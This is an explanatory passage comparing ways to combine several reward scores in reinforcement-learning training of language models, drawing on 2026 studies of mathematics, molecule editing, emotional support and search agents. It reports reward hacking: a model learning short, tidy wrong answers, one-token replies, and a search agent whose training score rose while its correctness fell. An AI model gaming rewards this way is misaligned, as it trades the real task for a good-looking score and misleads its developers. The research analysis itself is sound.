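A clean test of an aggregation rule would train copies of one model on the same prompts and scores, change only the rule, and count each copy's severe failures. The experiments on safe completion, MaxMin-RLHF and the Inada-style curve fall short because none compared its rule with a tuned sum of the same scores. Several studies from 2026 come closer, though most measure wrong answers and failed tasks rather than dangerous responses.

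### Nine methods, three objectives

Lu and Jiang compared their nine algorithms on two tasks, and tested the weighted sum and a method of their own on four more. Every task has one main objective and one or two others. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, every response gets separate yes-or-no scores for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. A response counts as clear if it marks its final answer and shows its steps, and as concise if it is shorter than the average response so far in training. The standard for conciseness therefore gets stricter as responses get shorter.

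Two of the methods, named after Nash and Chebyshev, adjust the objectives' weights during training. Nash-MTL models each update as a bargaining problem. An objective's gain is how fast the update would improve it, and the method looks for the direction with the highest product of gains. Each objective's weight is then 1 divided by its gain, so an objective that gains little counts for more. The Chebyshev method adds weighted rewards and keeps raising the relative weights of the objectives whose averages are furthest below their targets. The experiment therefore compares ways of setting weights and combining gradients. It doesn't test the rules that the two names suggest, which take the product or the minimum of each response's own scores.

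Lu and Jiang define interference as one objective falling from its peak while another improves. The fall has to exceed both the usual noise between evaluations and 15% of the objective's range. On MATH-500, they trained three small Qwen models, open language models from Alibaba, with each of the ten methods and found interference in 19 of the 30 runs. Accuracy was the objective that fell in all 19.

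The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. On two versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, 18 of the 20 runs showed interference. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, only the weighted sum did. Its accuracy fell 0.20 from its peak as responses shrank to about 210 tokens (word fragments). Larger models also differed. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.80 while its responses became clearer and shorter, but Ministral-8B's fell from 0.74 to 0.51.

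The Qwen3-1.7B result looks like evidence against the weighted sum, but it comes from a single run with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. When Lu and Jiang repeated the experiment with GRPO, the weighted sum no longer caused interference on that model. And on the Qwen2.5 base model, the sum was far from the worst method. It lost 0.14 from its peak accuracy, while a method called MGDA, which combines gradients, lost 0.42. (MGDA also ran without the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, so even this comparison changes more than the rule.)

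Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one objective, so Lu and Jiang also trained the Qwen2.5 base model on accuracy alone. Over three runs, its final accuracy averaged 0.535, compared with 0.359 when it was trained on the equal-weight sum of all three scores. Accuracy fell from its peak by 0.059 in the accuracy-only runs but by 0.141 with the sum, so most of the decline with the sum came from training on several objectives at once.

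The safety task provides little evidence about severe failures. Its harmlessness score came from a classifier that detects toxic language, so politely worded dangerous instructions could pass. The average score was already 0.999 before training and stayed there.

### Why an objective falls while the total rises

The formula for ideal training shows when this happens. Training multiplies a response's probability by exp(R/β) and rescales, where R is the response's combined reward. Write η for 1/β and suppose that η is small, so that the model changes only slightly. The exponential is then about 1 + ηR, and the new probability of response y is about

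p(y) × [1 + η(R(y) − average R)]

Multiplying this by score i and adding up over all responses gives the new average of score i. It differs from the old one by about

η × cov(sᵢ, R)

Under Lu and Jiang's covariance law, an objective improves if responses that do well on it also tend to get high combined rewards, and declines if they tend to get low ones.

Suppose the model is equally likely to write the sedative responses A, B and C. If the reward is the sum, its covariance with harmlessness is −0.016, so a small step of training makes the model less harmless. If the reward is the product, that covariance is +0.011 and harmlessness improves, but helpfulness and honesty have covariances of −0.006 and −0.009 with the reward, so they decline instead. Such interference is not always a fault, because a developer may want the model to give up some helpfulness for safety.

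In a weighted sum, an objective's covariance with the total is the weighted sum of its covariances with every objective's score, including its own. If a model rarely solves a problem, accuracy hardly varies between responses, so its variance adds little to its covariance with the total. Whether accuracy rises or falls can then depend on how it covaries with easier objectives.

Lu and Jiang's results fit the law on one task, which rewards following instructions, helpfulness and conciseness. Helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts and ended 0.04 below its starting value, while instruction-following gained 0.19. ("Helpfulness" here is a word count that stops earning credit at 150 words, so it pulls directly against conciseness.)

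On MATH-500, however, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though it had a negative covariance on almost no prompts. The law describes one small step, and Lu and Jiang conclude that it can't predict where a long run will end. They offer a second theory, in which training can stall near a poor solution if the model seldom writes the best response. That might explain why the same method succeeds on one model and fails on another. But some quantities in the theory require too much computation for real models, so Lu and Jiang haven't been able to turn it into a practical method.

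### Short, tidy and wrong

Yuan and colleagues saw accuracy fall much faster. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 10,000 mathematics problems, adding scores for accuracy, format and length with equal weights. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total score rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length scores together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2.

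The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn 2 points, while a correct answer that fails on format and length earns 1. Yuan and colleagues call this aggregation-induced reward hacking because the problem comes from adding the three rewards, each of which is reasonable on its own.

The sum gives its highest reward, 3 points, to a correct answer that also meets the other two requirements. But as short wrong answers become more common, more of GRPO's groups contain no correct answer, so training does little to restore the model's accuracy.

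Multiplying the scores wouldn't give accuracy priority either. If all three scores are yes or no, the product and max-min both give zero to a short wrong answer and to a correct answer in the wrong format, so a formatting error counts as much as a wrong answer. A developer who cares more about accuracy has to treat it differently from the other two scores, for example by rewarding format and length only when the answer is correct.

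### Weights that change during training

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, called AMRP, keeps the sum but changes its weights. Let mᵢ be a running average of score i, m the mean of those averages over all objectives, σᵢ the score's standard deviation and Δᵢ the latest change in mᵢ. With the default settings, AMRP multiplies three signals for each objective:

- shortfall: log[1 + exp(5(m − mᵢ))]
- volatility: 1 + σᵢ/mᵢ
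- lack of progress: log[1 + exp(−5Δᵢ)]

It then rescales the results so that the weights average 1. If accuracy averages 0.09 and format and length average 0.94 each, the shortfall signal alone would give weights of about 2.61 for accuracy and 0.20 for each of the others. A short wrong answer would earn about 0.4, and a correct answer that fails on format and length would earn 2.6.

Qwen3-4B averaged 60.7% accuracy on three sets of test problems when trained with AMRP, and 37.5% with fixed equal weights. The benefit varied a lot between tasks. When Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions with citations, using AMRP instead of fixed weights raised correctness from 37.4 to 65.7 and citation quality from 81.0 to 85.4. For general assistant responses, where scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence tend to rise together, AMRP raised Qwen3-4B's overall score only from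 78.9 to 79.5.

Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, uses the covariance law to decide when to raise a weight. It tracks the covariance between each objective's score and the advantage the response receives in training. If a running average of this covariance drops below a target, COVER raises that objective's weight, which can protect the objective before it starts to decline. COVER never lowers a weight directly.

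The target has to be high to make a difference. With an accuracy target of 0.15, the value in Lu and Jiang's list of settings, the drop on the Qwen2.5 base model averaged 0.165 over three runs, slightly more than the 0.149 with fixed weights. With a target of 0.40, the drop shrank to 0.101, and final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435. But accuracy then had 74% of the total weight, and conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. COVER also couldn't reverse a sudden collapse on a summarizing task. With or without it, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four, and their coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.24 to 0.05.

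Both methods apply the same weights to every response in a batch. They can improve an objective with a low average, but if an objective's average is good, they don't give extra weight to a rare severe failure.

### Evaluation needs a rule too

AMRP's success on mathematics depends on how the test scores are combined. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results, averaged over the three sets of problems. The two simpler adaptive methods come from DRBO, earlier work on dynamic weights. One raises the weights of objectives that have improved recently, and the other raises the weights of objectives with low scores. The geometric means and lowest scores are calculated from the first three columns.

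| Training weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 | 43.2 | 25.6 |
| Fixed and equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 | 69.3 | 37.5 |
| Favour recent improvement | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | **80.7** | **77.6** | 51.2 |
| Favour low scores | 43.5 | **97.0** | **96.9** | 79.2 | 74.2 | 43.5 |
| AMRP | **60.7** | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 | 66.6 | **60.7** |

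AMRP has the highest accuracy, and its lowest score is higher than the other models' lowest scores. But it is the worst of the four trained models by the plain average or the geometric mean. It beats fixed weights by the power mean only when p is below about −0.4, and the best of the other methods only when p is below about −3.5. Someone who trained with AMRP because the equal-weight sum seemed wrong would have little reason to judge the result by an equal-weight average. They would still need to choose another rule, and that choice affects which model ranks first.

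The level of aggregation matters here too. A user wants answers that are both correct and in the right format. Applying the bounds on joint success from the coding example to each set of problems and averaging the results shows that between 39% and 61% of AMRP's responses meet both requirements, compared with 32% to 38% with fixed weights. AMRP does better than fixed weights on this measure, although the geometric mean of the averages ranks it lower. The range for the method that favours recent improvement is 47% to 51%, so we can't tell from the published averages whether AMRP beats it.

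The format and length scores also mean different things on different problems. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need long solutions, which may hit the limit on response length before the model can close its answer properly. A model may therefore get a low length score for seriously attempting a hard problem and a high one for giving up early.

### Is the rule or the training to blame?

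A model can score low on an objective because sacrificing it raises the combined score under the training rule, or because training failed to find a policy with a higher combined score. One way to tell is to score all the trained models with the rule used to train one of them. If another model scores higher than that one, training missed a better policy under that rule.

By this test, Yuan and colleagues' fixed-weight model is largely a failure of training. The model whose weights favour recent improvement scores higher on accuracy, format and length, so the equal-weight sum and any other rule that rewards higher averages also rank it higher. Even fixed weights produced a better model when accuracy had twice the weight of each other objective. That model scored 45.9% on accuracy, 97.2% on format and 97.1% on length, all higher than with equal weights.

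The choice of algorithm also affected accuracy a lot. With the same equal weights, accuracy was 37.5% with GRPO, 52.5% with GDPO and 54.3% with PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards. With PPO, AMRP added only 3.5 percentage points. Within each algorithm, Yuan and colleagues changed only the weighting. But every method they tested is a weighted sum, so the results show how much the weights and the algorithm matter but don't show how a product or a minimum would perform.

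Lu and Jiang's Chebyshev method gives an even clearer example. On the instruction-following task, the model trained with this method wrote one-token responses, which scored 0.00 for helpfulness, 0.24 for following instructions and 1.00 for conciseness. The model trained on the equal-weight sum scored 0.72, 0.69 and 0.90. If the targets are perfect scores, the largest shortfall is 1.00 for the first model and 0.31 for the second, so the model trained on the sum is better even by the Chebyshev rule.

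The decline on MATH-500 looks more like a consequence of the rule. Lu and Jiang's model trained on all three scores averaged 0.359 for accuracy, 0.992 for clarity and 0.969 for conciseness, a total of 2.32. The model trained on accuracy alone totalled 2.03, because its responses were four times as long and less often clear. The equal-weight sum is therefore higher for the less accurate model. Each run has its own standard for conciseness, but judging both models by the stricter one would widen the gap. A developer who thinks this is a bad trade disagrees with the weights or the rule, and a better algorithm wouldn't settle that disagreement. A more capable model might avoid the trade, as Qwen3-8B did.

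### Means and minimums on the same molecules

*C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compares a sum with a product most directly. It trains a language model to edit drug molecules, improving the properties that fall short, such as toxicity, while keeping the others within a narrow range. An edit succeeds only if it does both. Within each group of rows below, the starting model, data and algorithm are the same, so moving from the arithmetic mean to the nonlinear rule changes only how the scores are combined.

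| Reward | Success (%) | Strict success (%) | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.7 | 14.4 | 0.58 |
| GRPO, arithmetic mean | 24.2 | 11.2 | 0.35 |
| GRPO, geometric mean | 39.7 | 17.1 | 0.58 |
| GRPO, geometric mean of rescaled scores | **48.9** | **25.1** | **0.59** |
| GDPO, arithmetic mean | 9.5 | 4.5 | 0.28 |
| GDPO, smooth minimum | 37.3 | 15.6 | 0.57 |
| GDPO, smooth minimum of rescaled scores | 47.0 | 25.0 | **0.59** |

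Strict success also requires the model to keep the molecule's core structure. With either algorithm, training on the arithmetic mean made the model worse. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the model optimizing a few easy properties at the expense of the rest.

The properties have very different units, which can distort an arithmetic mean but not the ranking by a geometric mean. This difference in units could explain part of the gap under GRPO. It is a weaker explanation under GDPO, which divides each property's scores by their standard deviation before combining them. The gap between the sum and the smooth minimum was even larger under GDPO.

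The rescaling passes each property through a sigmoid, so a property that just reaches its target scores 0.5 and further improvement soon adds very little. A sum of these rescaled scores would also discourage the model from pushing one property far past its target. Gao and colleagues didn't test such a sum in this experiment, so it might provide some of the product's advantage. The definition of success also favours rules that penalise any single failure, as the definition of a win did in the log-sigmoid experiment.

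These results are good evidence that an untuned sum can train a model badly when a task's requirements must all be met. They are weaker evidence about assistants, because programs calculate or predict each property of a molecule, and few people would accept a molecule that is excellent on one property and unusable on another. People disagree about whether the same is true of helpfulness and harmlessness in an assistant.

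### Putting a gate on emotional support

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACES*, combine a sum and a product to train a model for emotional-support conversations that include images. The model first describes what it sees, the user's emotion and the situation, then chooses a support strategy and writes a reply. Five scores from 0 to 1 cover these steps, and the combined reward is

average(visual, emotion, situation) × strategy × reply

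Ren and colleagues average a response's scores on three kinds of understanding, then multiply that average by its scores for strategy and for the reply. A response in the wrong format gets zero. A response that scores 0.9 on each kind of understanding, 0.25 on strategy and 0.5 on the reply gets a reward of 0.11, while one that scores 0.6 on everything gets 0.22. A simple average of all five scores would rank the first response higher, at 0.69 against 0.60. Ren and colleagues average the understanding scores because those scores give complementary evidence about the user's state, and because multiplying all five could make training too sensitive to noise.

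A version trained without the gate did slightly worse than the full version on five of six automatic measures. One of the five was the empathy gap, which measures how far a reply's empathy departs from a human reference (0.406 without the gate against 0.364 with it, where lower is better). The version without the gate did slightly better on the sixth, a measure of word overlap with the reference. Removing the method's system for crediting individual parts of a response worsened results more, raising the empathy gap to 0.490.

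The effect may be small partly because the combined reward has a limited role in this method. Each part of a response gets an advantage based on its own score. The combined reward only shrinks the positive advantages of responses that do poorly overall and leaves negative ones unchanged. None of the six measures counts severe failures, such as a reply that would make a distressed person feel worse.

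Ren and colleagues also compared their gate with a linear rule, a geometric mean and a Chebyshev rule, but offline, without training a model on each. Such a comparison can show which candidates a rule would rank highly, but not what a model would learn from thousands of updates. The experiments on mathematics show how much the two can differ.

### A search agent that stopped getting answers right

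In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) gives the background to the summed reward described earlier, which was used to train an agent that answers questions by searching for information. The reward added a correctness score, measured by word overlap with the right answer, to a bonus and several penalties for how the agent searched.

At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference in about 26.8% of test cases. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The agent was making only about one search per question, and its answers looked well supported by what it found. Training collapsed at step 1,302 as responses grew too long. Doubling the length limit only delayed the collapse to step 1,416.

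Verma replaced the sum with a correctness gate. If F is the correctness score and X is the total of the bonus and penalties, the new reward is

F + F × σ(F) × X

where σ is the sigmoid. The multiplier F × σ(F) is 0 when F is 0, about 0.31 when F is 0.5 and about 0.73 when F is 1. Good search habits therefore earn nothing unless the answer is at least partly right. Verma prefers this smooth gate to a strict yes-or-no one because a nearly correct answer still gets some credit for them.

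Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped, and argues that changing the weights would only have moved the problem elsewhere. This is right for groups in which every answer is completely wrong. The bonus and penalties are then the only source of differences in reward, and GRPO would train on those differences whatever the weights if the gate didn't remove them. But the argument is too strong as a claim about how answers are ranked, because a large enough weight on correctness would put any fully correct answer above any wrong one.

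The new formula also removes penalties when an agent gets a question completely wrong, so the agent isn't penalised for making twenty repeated searches along the way. The lunar robot's penalties shrank in a similar way when it did something unsafe. A developer who wants to discourage some behaviour even in failed attempts, such as deleting a user's files, would have to keep that penalty outside the gate. Because the account follows successive versions of one agent, it doesn't establish how much of the recovery came from the gate.
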